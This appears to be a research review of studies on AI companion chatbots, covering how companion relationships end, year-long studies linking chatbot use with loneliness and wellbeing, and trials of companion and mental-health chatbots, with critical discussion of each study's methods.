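Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how relationships with AI companions end, using posts from five Reddit forums. In a random sample of 500 posts, 10% were about an ending or disruption. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, though they may also have been readier for it to end. People who thought a change might be reversible got stuck trying to fix their companion. Grief researchers call this kind of situation ambiguous loss, because the person or thing is neither fully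 present nor fully gone.

They propose four principles for companies:

1. *Give people closure.* One of their designs is a companion in the shape of a cloud, with a lifespan that the user knows from the start.
2. *Help people recover.* The chatbot should support them in new activities and relationships, so that they don't keep trying to bring back the old version.
3. *Treat roleplay as practice.* The app should mark it clearly as fiction and limit it.
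4. *Leave people with skills they can use with others.* A companion's last conversations might go over what the user has learned about talking to people.

*What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, also reports recommendations for advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and chat histories that users can download and read. It is not yet known whether these design proposals reduce anyone's grief.

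Lai suggests letting people keep an old model as an option, and *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends a short period in which both models are available. Both proposals give users time to adjust, but may also keep them hoping that the old model will stay. OpenAI probably encouraged that hope when it brought GPT-4o back after protests and Altman said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to offer it. That gave attached users a reason to keep using the model and keep protesting. If OpenAI had announced in August when the model would be withdrawn, users would have had the extra months without the uncertainty.

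Users can sometimes also move a companion elsewhere, though this may not work for everyone. Doubao gave users three months to transfer their characters to a sister app, while Alibaba's Qwen shut its companions down immediately. Chen made the transfer and paid for a new version of her ex on another platform, but neither felt the same. For someone like her, a saved chat history may be worth having as a keepsake, even if it can't restore the companion.

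A farewell could also backfire. Replika's goodbye message made one woman reconsider deleting the app, and a company that designs a moving last conversation could easily use it on customers who are trying to leave. It would be safer to offer a farewell only when the company is ending the service.

Companies will sometimes have good reasons to act quickly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s a much-needed step, although some users described it as "absolute hell". But most retirements aren't emergencies, and companies could use them to learn what helps. OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Different people used the two models, so comparing their reactions wouldn't show which notice period was better. OpenAI could instead give a random half of one model's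 users 30 days' notice and the other half 90, then ask everyone, three months after their access ended, how they were and whom they now confided in. This would show whether longer notice helps people let go or just postpones the distress.

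## Users followed for a year

Suppose Carol is lonelier in August than she was in January. A quarrel with her sister may have left her lonely, and she turned to the chatbot for company. Or using the chatbot may have led her to phone people less, which made her lonely. If both happened, her loneliness and her chatbot use would each increase the other.

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a month or less, which gives a loop like that little time to build up. Three research teams have followed people for about a year while they used chatbots however they liked. Nobody assigned the amount of use, so these studies, like the 28-day trial's finding that heavier users did worse, can't establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. They do give some information about which came first.

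### Telling which came first

With a single survey, researchers can see that lonely people use chatbots more, but not why. With two or more surveys they can fit a cross-lagged model, which predicts each variable at one survey from both variables at the survey before:

use now = a × use before + b × loneliness before + error

loneliness now = c × loneliness before + d × use before + error

The numbers a and c measure how much people stay the same from one survey to the next, and the error covers everything the model leaves out. If b is above zero, then of two people who used chatbots equally, the lonelier one tended to use them more by the next survey. If d is above zero, then of two equally lonely people, the one who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier by the next survey.

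For example (with invented figures), Carol and a colleague both rate their loneliness at 3 in January, but Carol rates her chatbot use at 4 and the colleague at 1. If d is 0.05, the model predicts that Carol will be (4 − 1) × 0.05 = 0.15 points lonelier than the colleague in May.

That prediction could come true even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose Carol's closest friend moves away in April. She starts talking to the chatbot more right away, but her loneliness grows slowly over the summer as visits become rarer. The May survey records the extra use and the September survey records the loneliness, so in the model the chatbot appears to cause loneliness that the friend's move caused. Some versions of the model compare each person with their own average. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as shyness, but not the effect of a change during the year, such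 as a friend moving away.

If a question captures only part of how lonely people are, two people can give the same answer even though one is lonelier. The lonelier person is likely to be using the chatbot more and to give a lonelier answer next time. Chatbot use will then predict later loneliness even if it doesn't affect it.

### Loneliness before and after social use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked for links in both directions by surveying 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which could mean asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking companionship. Each survey also included one question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and a broader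 measure of social connection.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that, on the single question about isolation, people who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more socially four months later, and people whose use increased tended to feel more isolated at the following survey. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

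In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that a person's sense of being connected to others is fairly stable, so she wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape it within months, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but the more worrying result, the link from use to isolation, appeared only on a single-question measure. A single question is usually a rougher measure than a longer scale, and rough measurement can create such a link where none exists. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

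If the result is real, it doesn't contradict the trials in which a chat relieved loneliness for a while, because someone can feel better after a chat and still be slightly more isolated four months later.

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is better, because that link appeared on both measures. If loneliness leads people to use chatbots, though, a breakup should too. Participants who went through one tended to feel less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. Perhaps too few participants had a breakup for the effect to show, or perhaps they relied on a chatbot in the first weeks and had stopped by the period that the next survey covered.

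### Less time with other people

In each survey, at least 70% of Folk and Dunn's participants weren't using chatbots socially, so their results provide little evidence about people who are deeply involved with a companion app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied such people in *Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

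The researchers scored the intensity of app use with seven questions, including how long people chatted each day, whether chatting was part of their routine and whether they would be sorry to lose the chatbots. They also measured how much people used the chatbots for companionship and how freely people confided in them.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average in the first survey were, other things being equal, 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. They also went on to use the chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and to confide in them more (0.28), after adjusting for how much they did so at the start. These figures compare people with one another, so they don't mean that use was growing. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

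Zhang and colleagues then tested whether chatbot use goes with lower well-being because it displaces time with people. Their calculation for intensive use has two steps:

1. People who were one standard deviation higher on intensity spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 standard deviations.
2. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had higher well-being, by 0.14 standard deviations.

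Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. The well-being scale runs from 1 to 7, and the published figures for each question imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. So a user whose use is one standard deviation more intensive than another's would score about 0.03 points lower in well-being by this route. The indirect effects for companionship and confiding were also about −0.02. The researchers also traced a path from intensive use in the first survey, through intensive use in the second, to well-being, and found an indirect effect of −0.03.

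The link between intensive chatbot use and lower well-being shrank from −0.08 to −0.06 when Zhang and colleagues allowed for time spent with people, so less time with people accounts for roughly a quarter of it. They conclude that this is the main explanation because the remaining link was no longer statistically significant. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, however, the remaining link was −0.11 and still significant. Most of the link therefore has some other explanation, which could be anything from what people talk about with the chatbots to what made them unhappy in the first place.

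Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, with a single question about the past week. Their data therefore can't distinguish users who had started spending less time with other people from users who had always spent little.

The later well-being scores came from that same second survey. The researchers could adjust for how users had felt a year earlier, but couldn't tell whether seeing few people made users feel low that month or the reverse. Their model also didn't include a path from earlier well-being to later chatbot use, which is close to the direction that Folk and Dunn's data better supported.

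One of the researchers' checks points to the same uncertainty. They replaced the second survey's measure of use with simulated values for earlier points in the year, and the link with well-being weakened as those points got closer to the first survey. This would happen if recent use does the harm, but also if unhappy people chat more while they are unhappy.

Of the original participants, 743 (62.9%) didn't complete the second survey. The researchers couldn't contact about 700 of them because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them. Those who returned had started out with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't, which makes some of the averages misleading. Character.AI users' average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but part of the drop may reflect who came back. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their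 models for each person's estimated chance of returning, but the adjustment relies on what people reported in the first survey, so it can't account for what happened to them afterwards.

### From practical tasks to feelings

Carol first used the chatbot for emails to suppliers and ended up telling it about her sister. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, writes that many users of general-purpose assistants turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, but gives no figures. The year-long studies give some idea of how common this shift is, though none observed it directly in people like Carol.

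Average social use in Folk and Dunn's surveys did not rise over the year, and the share of participants who used chatbots socially stayed between 26% and 30%. This suggests that practical users were not drifting towards social use in large numbers, although some people may have started while others stopped. On Character.AI, among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 in the first survey to 217 in the second. But Character.AI is built around characters to talk to, so hardly anyone starts using it for practical tasks.

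The evidence about general-purpose assistants comes mainly from an experiment and its follow-up. In the summer of 2024, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about things like stress, health and relationships for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025).

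By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot, and one had cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT. On average, attachment ratings rose by 61% in this group and 28% in the comparison group (p = 0.035 for the difference). These percentages are large partly because the scale has only five points, so going from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100%.

Dependence did not increase more in the group that talked about personal matters. The questionnaire covered over-reliance, excessive use, neglect of other things, withdrawal and loss of control, and scores rose by 9% in that group and 10% in the comparison group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +10 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Still, people can evidently become attached to a chatbot within five weeks without becoming noticeably more dependent on it. (They also knew that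 the researchers could read their conversations, which may have kept some of them from confiding as they otherwise would.)

A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the 149 again. The two original groups no longer differed detectably in problematic use, which averaged 1.68 out of 5 among those who had been told to talk about personal matters and 1.52 among the others (p = 0.23). This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that confiding in a chatbot for a few weeks leads to long-term problems. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

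Suh and colleagues therefore combined the groups and looked at the motives for using AI that people had reported at the end of the five weeks. These were escaping problems, social contact, entertainment, and practical ends such as learning. Stronger motives of every kind predicted more problematic use a year later. An increase of one standard deviation in social motives went with a score 0.33 points higher on the five-point scale, compared with 0.20 points for practical motives.

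The follow-up survey also asked how often people used AI and what for. Emotional purposes, meaning using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, accounted for more of the link than frequency did:

| Motive a year earlier | Share of the link that emotional purposes account for | Share that frequency accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 52% | 17% |
| Social | 77% | 22% |
| Entertainment | 57% | 19% |
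| Practical | 94% | 39% |

The shares in a row can add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately. They warn that the percentages are unstable in such a small sample, so the order matters more than the exact figures.

The surprising result is in the last row, which suggests that people with strong practical motives had problems a year later mostly if they were also using AI for their feelings. Suh and colleagues take this to mean that the risk lies in a drift towards emotional use, which would fit Carol well. But they acknowledge that they asked about purposes only at the end, so they didn't see anyone drift. Some of these people may have been using AI for both work and feelings from the start.

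Motives may not have come before the problems either. The researchers measured problematic use only in the follow-up, and people who were already struggling to control their use in 2024 would probably have reported strong motives then. The problematic-use questionnaire also includes a question about turning to AI when helpless or anxious, which is nearly the same as using it to manage feelings, but the result held when the researchers left that question out.

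Very few participants had serious problems. Only 7 of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the study mostly explains why some people have slightly more trouble than others who have hardly any. It provides little evidence about people with serious problems, such as those who stay up until three every night using a chatbot.

The same participants answered the dependence questionnaire three times. Their average rose from 6.0 before the experiment to 6.9 at the follow-up, on a scale from 5 to 20, while their attitudes to AI became less positive. This slightly resembles the four-week trial with the friendship-seeking chatbot, in which people came to like a warm chatbot slightly less and miss it slightly more, although an opinion of AI in general is different from enjoyment of one's own chatbot. Without a group of non-users, there is no way to tell whether dependence rose because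 of anything these people did or because AI had become harder to avoid by 2025.

Suh and colleagues' data also offer some evidence on whether loneliness precedes problematic use. Problematic use at the follow-up had almost no correlation with people's loneliness before the experiment (0.03), but it did correlate with their loneliness at the follow-up (0.29). Problematic use may make people lonely, or something else may cause both. These results don't rule out an effect of early loneliness, because the original researchers deliberately recruited lonely people, and such an effect is hard to detect when most of the sample is fairly lonely.

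### Which kind of displacement

The three studies can't simply be added together, because they asked different people about different things:

| | Folk and Dunn | Zhang and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Adults in four countries, most of whom didn't use chatbots socially | American users of Character.AI | American adults from an earlier experiment |
| Number at the start | 2,149 | 1,182 | 149 |
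| Number who stayed to the end | 979 completed all four surveys | 439 | 114 |
| What they measured about chatbot use | How often people used chatbots socially | Intensity, companionship and confiding | Motives, purposes and frequency |
| Main outcome | Isolation and social connection | Well-being | Problematic use |
| Earlier measure of that outcome | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people, and only once, so none of the three studies shows that a chatbot reduced anyone's contact with people. The best evidence for that is still the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks.

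They also tested whether displacement explained their result. People who gave up AI were spending more time socialising after one week, which partly accounted for their being less lonely at the end (an indirect effect of −0.025). Satisfaction with their social lives accounted for somewhat more (−0.054). The socialising came before the loneliness score, an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' single survey. But the researchers didn't assign the socialising, so people who went out more may have had other reasons to feel less lonely. Time spent working didn't change detectably, so the extra socialising doesn't seem to have reduced it.

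When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the people who gave up AI mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. But 42.3% noticed little or no change. AI therefore seems to displace social contact in at least two ways, by taking up time and by removing reasons to get in touch, and many people don't notice either.

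People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving up AI (p = 0.021), but those who used it more each day did not benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so removing it changes more. If so, a four-week trial with new users would miss most of the effect. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to how long they have used it.

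These studies offer little evidence that chatbots replace people's friends within a year. Folk and Dunn found no significant fall in social connection after people used chatbots more. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to a chatbot about personal matters came to rely on it more as a main source of emotional support than the comparison group did (2.46 against 1.52 on a five-point scale of agreement). But they were hardly more likely to say that AI had become a main source of social contact and cut into their time with friends and family (1.34 against 1.25).

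The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of displacement, in which a chatbot replaces some contact with other people and leaves users slightly lonelier than they would otherwise be. This can happen even to people who never confide in a chatbot. It is less clear whether the effect is worse for those who do, since the only evidence for that is one question about isolation and an indirect effect of about −0.02.

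## Where the same features help people

A chatbot can make people feel less lonely for an evening even if it leaves them slightly lonelier over a year. In several randomised trials, a warm, patient and constantly available chatbot helped people somewhat, and in one the benefit was still there after six months. The trials differ in the chatbot's purpose, how long people used it and what the researchers compared it with. Those differences give some idea of when the features that draw Carol in would be good for her.

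### Fifteen minutes with a caring chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to a chatbot that the researchers presented as a person, and the analysis included only those who believed this. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

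| What people did | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, and better than YouTube. The groups are too small to establish either claim. Loneliness fell by 0.4 points more with a person than with the chatbot, but a rough 95% interval, calculated from the reported averages and test statistics, runs from about 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the person's. That range is nearly twice as large as the relief itself, which was about 7 points. The chatbot's 3.7-point advantage over YouTube could also be chance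 (p is roughly 0.12 by the same method). Chatting was clearly better than sitting alone doing nothing, which made people lonelier.

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, provides firmer evidence and some indication of why the chat helped. It used three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 but with different instructions. One was a caring companion, another helped with any subject but gave formal, unemotional answers, and the third could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the formal assistant, and didn't change with the limited one. The gap between the companion and the formal assistant was 0.38 standard deviations.

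People also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, meaning that it paid attention and understood them. The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounts for about 6 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant. As in the farewell experiment, though, the researchers didn't randomly assign how heard people felt. People rated both their loneliness and the chatbot straight after the chat, so someone who had enjoyed it may have answered everything more favourably.

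It could be that any chance to unburden oneself would have worked. The version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that self-disclosure and distraction alone don't explain the effect. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar on the research, adds that chatting reduced loneliness more than writing a journal did, and that the loneliest people gained the most. (People who are unusually lonely when a study begins often feel somewhat better a little later anyway, so a pattern like this can appear even without a chatbot.)

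### Relief that recurs without building up

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. The main analysis covers the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and similar across the other six.

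After a chat, the chatbot users' loneliness was about 5 points lower than the control group's, and that gap neither grew nor shrank detectably during the week. It would have grown if the benefit had built up. Both groups became less lonely over the week, perhaps because a daily question about one's feelings is itself a little comforting.

The comparison also favours the chatbot, since one group answered within minutes of a friendly conversation and the other answered whenever they opened the survey. A fairer test of lasting relief would survey both groups at random times of day.

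According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Replika's investors told De Freitas that reducing loneliness was one of the app's main features. These experiments suggest that a companion app can reduce loneliness for an evening. But relief that works every time and has mostly gone by the next day also gives people a good reason to come back every day. The study can't show whether participants would have come back without the $15 bonus they earned for completing the week.

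### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion in a 21-day trial. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing games such as Wordle and Connections. The games are a good comparison because both activities are solitary, involve typing, and come with rewards and subscription ads. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots to prove they had taken part, and 155 finished.

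The two groups didn't differ detectably in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendship, belonging and support) or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With groups of 78 and 77 people, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations. It therefore rules out a large effect in either direction, but not one as small as those in the larger trials.

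The one difference between the groups was that Replika users reported a stronger desire for connection after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, though not after three. This would be encouraging if it were a wish to connect with other people, as Guingrich and Graziano describe it, but the questions ask whether participants want someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A person looking forward to the next chat with Replika could agree with all of them.

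The trial's main positive finding is that people who saw Replika as human-like, for example by crediting it with feelings or consciousness, were much more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). But they didn't score any differently on the social health questionnaire. In the other group, people who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported a larger social impact from them (0.33 over the whole trial). A word game is unlikely to change friendships by seeming conscious, so some of the correlation probably comes from people who give high ratings to everything.

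Nobody randomised how human-like Replika seemed, either. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more human-like, and they may have been more likely to notice a benefit. Loneliness at the start made no detectable difference to how human-like Replika seemed.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing after the trial and 26 still were. In the Replika group, 14 had kept using the app and 6 still were. Most people who are given a companion app and paid to use it evidently find it easy to stop. People who download one because they are lonely might not, and the trial was designed to include hardly any of them. Continued use also isn't the same as dependence. Someone who plays Wordle every morning has a habit, but it has an obvious stopping point because there is only one new puzzle a day.

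### A fellow student instead of a chatbot

The two-week student trial seems to contradict De Freitas and colleagues, because texting another student reduced loneliness but texting an empathetic chatbot didn't. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow first-year, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. Sam's instructions were to listen, validate feelings and check in, like a caring friend. Students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

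Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam, which was no better than the result for journaling, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The amount of texting doesn't seem to explain the difference, because, according to Gizmodo, students in both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day on average.

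Students felt less bad after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but they weren't less lonely two weeks later. Similarly, De Freitas and colleagues found that during a week of daily chats, people felt better each time but the benefit didn't accumulate. The two teams disagree mostly because one measured loneliness within minutes of a chat and the other measured it after the trial was over. They also used different human partners. One used strangers from a website for paid studies, who were gone after 15 minutes, and the other used fellow first-years, whom the students might see again in class.

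Li suggests that chatbots don't offer people the chance to give something back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li's explanation is an interpretation of the messages, since the researchers didn't vary how much students could give. A company could also misapply it by making its chatbot sound lonely so that users feel they are giving something back. Replika users described chatbots that sounded lonely, and felt guilty about neglecting them.

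De Freitas raises objections to the comparison in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*:

- The students in the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, so they weren't quite strangers, and the trial may partly have measured the effect of that meeting.
- It's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. This matters less if the four-week trial with the friendship-seeking chatbot is any guide, because memory barely changed how people felt about that chatbot.
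- Another student can introduce someone to more people. If this explains the result, it is a good reason to prefer the human partner, though it does mean that texting alone may not deserve the credit.

Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, acknowledges that university students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot companion might be worth more to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, observes that people make better companions than bots only if somebody asks them to show up. The researchers did that in the trial, but nobody has assigned Carol a partner who will answer her texts. At eleven at night, her realistic alternative to a chatbot may be writing in a journal.

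After the trial, students with a human partner were more likely to keep up the routine than those with the chatbot or the journal. Talking to the human partner took the same effort as talking to the chatbot and did more to reduce loneliness.

### Chatbots built to improve well-being

General companion chatbots are designed for conversation, but a few products use the same kind of language model, and much of the same warmth, to get people to do something after the chat. Three trials of these products had better results than the Replika trial, although all three compared the chatbot with no app.

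*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a six-week student trial published in *NEJM AI*, tested Flourish, the wellbeing app that never pressured users who said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use the app or to wait. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the student feels, talks it over briefly, and suggests something to do, such as a breathing exercise, a walk or paying someone a compliment. Sunnie is supposed to guide students who have a conflict with someone towards talking to that person. Students were asked to use the app at least twice a week, which took roughly 5 to 20 minutes.

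By week six, students with the app had more positive feelings than the others (by 0.33 standard deviations), but the groups didn't differ in negative feelings. Measured as change over the six weeks, the social results were about as large as the result for positive feelings. Students' sense of belonging on campus rose slightly more with the app (p = 0.03), and loneliness, which fell in both groups, fell slightly faster (p = 0.04). The result for closeness to the university itself, which others have cited as a benefit of the app, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change detectably.

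With this many outcomes and so many p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, any one of the results could easily be a fluke, but it's unlikely that all of them are. A bigger concern is that students on the waiting list knew they didn't have the app, so some of the benefit may come from students expecting the app to help. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it.

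*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial and declares no financial ties. The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and randomly gave half of them free access to an app called Mindsurf. The other half received access after six months. Mindsurf combines a mood diary and guided exercises with an AI agent that discusses only mental health. The agent is trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that lift their mood.

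Over the six months, the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, within the range the researchers give for psychotherapy. Sleep improved too, and women missed less work. The share of women using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 36% at two months and fewer than 10% at six months, and total use averaged 242 minutes. The women with the largest gains weren't the heaviest users. They had apparently learned habits such as sleep routines and setting boundaries, and kept them up without the app.

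A company that measured success by engagement would have concluded that Mindsurf was failing. By contrast, the relief people got from De Freitas and colleagues' companion depended on having just chatted with it. The two studies are very different, but the contrast suggests that it is useful to ask of any chatbot what benefit the user keeps after closing it.

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, comes closest to being a treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports on 106 people diagnosed with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among those with depression, and participants said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. Depression often eases somewhat without treatment, so the comparison with people on a waiting list matters more than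 the 51% fall. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than those on the waiting list for all three conditions.

The comparison with a waiting list shows that Therabot is better than waiting for treatment, which is the alternative many patients face, but not that it matches a therapist. The Therabot researchers warn against extending their result to companion apps, which nobody has trained or evaluated for treating clinical symptoms. Psychiatric News reports that after a 2026 trial of another conversational agent in young adults, the researchers recommended such tools mainly as an early step or an addition to other care.

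### Thirty students and suicidal thoughts

In a survey published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and three colleagues asked 1,006 students who used Replika open questions about what it had done for them. Thirty students (3%) wrote that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They raised the subject unprompted, so more students may have had that experience. De Freitas cites the survey and notes that these 30 were more likely to be depressed than the other users. In the whole sample, 90% of students were lonely, against 53% of comparable students.

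It would be wrong to dismiss these accounts. Someone who is awake and desperate at three in the morning may need a reply more than they need a good reply, and availability and lack of judgement are what a friend or a helpline sometimes can't offer. But people often repeat the figure as if Replika had prevented 3% of users from killing themselves, and the survey can't support that:

- Thinking about suicide is much more common than attempting it, and the thoughts often pass. The students can't know what would have happened without the app.
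- There was no comparison group. Students with another outlet, such as a diary or a dog, might have credited that.
- The sample consisted of people who were using Replika. Those whom it had failed or made worse are likelier to have left, and a survey can't hear from anyone who died.

De Freitas also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to messages about depression and self-harm. Both findings can be true of the same app. Researchers would need to follow a large group of users and similar non-users through crises to know whether the app saves more people than it harms, and no one has done this.

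### Which users benefit

Averages can hide people who do well and people who do badly, so some researchers sort users into types. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) used survey answers from 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used AI for social purposes. Three quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. Latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, produced five types. These ranged from people who treated the AI as an object (8.3%) to people who had an intimate bond with it (6.5%).

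Group membership explained 34% of the variation in how connected and cared for the AI made people feel, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The first figure is high partly because Sahandi and Banks formed the groups from questions about closeness to the AI and then asked whether the AI made people feel close. The second figure is more informative, because it shows that how much closeness people get from a chatbot is only weakly related to how lonely they are.

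The small group with the closest bond to the AI was the least lonely, scoring 2.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who treated it as an object. The bond may reduce loneliness, or people with a full social life may also be quick to befriend a chatbot. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Two other details are relevant to Carol. The people closest to their AI also valued its practical usefulness the most, so work and companionship went together. Even this group was lukewarm about whether the AI could feel anything (3.9 out of 7). This makes one possible reading of Guingrich and Graziano's result less likely, namely that people benefit from a chatbot because they believe it has a mind.

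Sahandi and Banks also list earlier attempts to sort users. In one, Liu and colleagues grouped AI companion users by loneliness, amount of use and problematic use. They called one of the seven groups "Fulfilled Dependent" and another "Socially Challenged Frequent". These names suggest that heavy users are not all alike and that dependent users are not necessarily unhappy.

Guingrich and Graziano found that more vulnerable Replika users reported about the same social impact as other users. They compared the 31 users who scored worst on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health with the other 47. With so few people, only a very large difference would have shown up. Nobody has yet found a questionnaire that predicts whether a companion will do a user good.

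### What differed between the settings

The trials that went well shared several features besides a warm chatbot, and researchers have tested only some of those features by random assignment.

| What differed | The relevant evidence | Tested by randomisation? |
|---|---|---|
| A caring manner | Companion against formal assistant, same model | Yes, for loneliness just after a chat |
| A person instead of a chatbot | Two weeks of texting | Yes, among first-year students |
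| A set goal | Flourish, Mindsurf and Therabot had one, and Replika didn't | No |
| An end point | Three months of Mindsurf against six | In part |
| Encouragement to contact people | Flourish suggests it | Not yet |
| Other support at hand | Students had campus services, and Mindsurf users turned to therapists more | No |
| The user's motive | Most participants hadn't sought out a companion | No |
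| Who pays for continued use | Researchers gave people access free | No |

**A caring manner** is the best-tested of these features, and it does help, though briefly. In the four-week trial that varied warmth, warmer models had no detectable effect on health. This result supports neither a company's claim that a warm chatbot has lasting benefits nor a critic's assumption that a colder one would help lonely people.

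A goal lets both the user and the designer see when the chatbot has served its purpose. If Carol's app were meant to help people repair quarrels, it would have done that once she and her sister were talking again. Having a goal may explain the better results, but this is a guess, because Replika and Mindsurf also differ in their users, their content and the outcomes that researchers measured. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same chatbot but only half of them a goal.

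After three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomised the women with the app again and let some keep it for three more months. Those women used it 39% more but gained nothing further, which is unusually direct evidence that more access isn't always better. It doesn't show that a deadline helps, because most women had gradually stopped using the app on their own. People might also miss an app as soon as it stopped if it had taught them nothing lasting.

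**Contact with people.** Cachia and colleagues suspect that Flourish improved belonging because it encouraged students to thank or compliment someone. Their trial couldn't separate this effect from those of the mood check-ins, the breathing exercises or the chatbot's company, and only 10% of students spontaneously mentioned a social benefit. A new trial listed on Veeva will instruct one group to invite a friend or relative to join them on the app. If those students do better than students who use the app alone, there will be some experimental support for encouraging users to involve other people.

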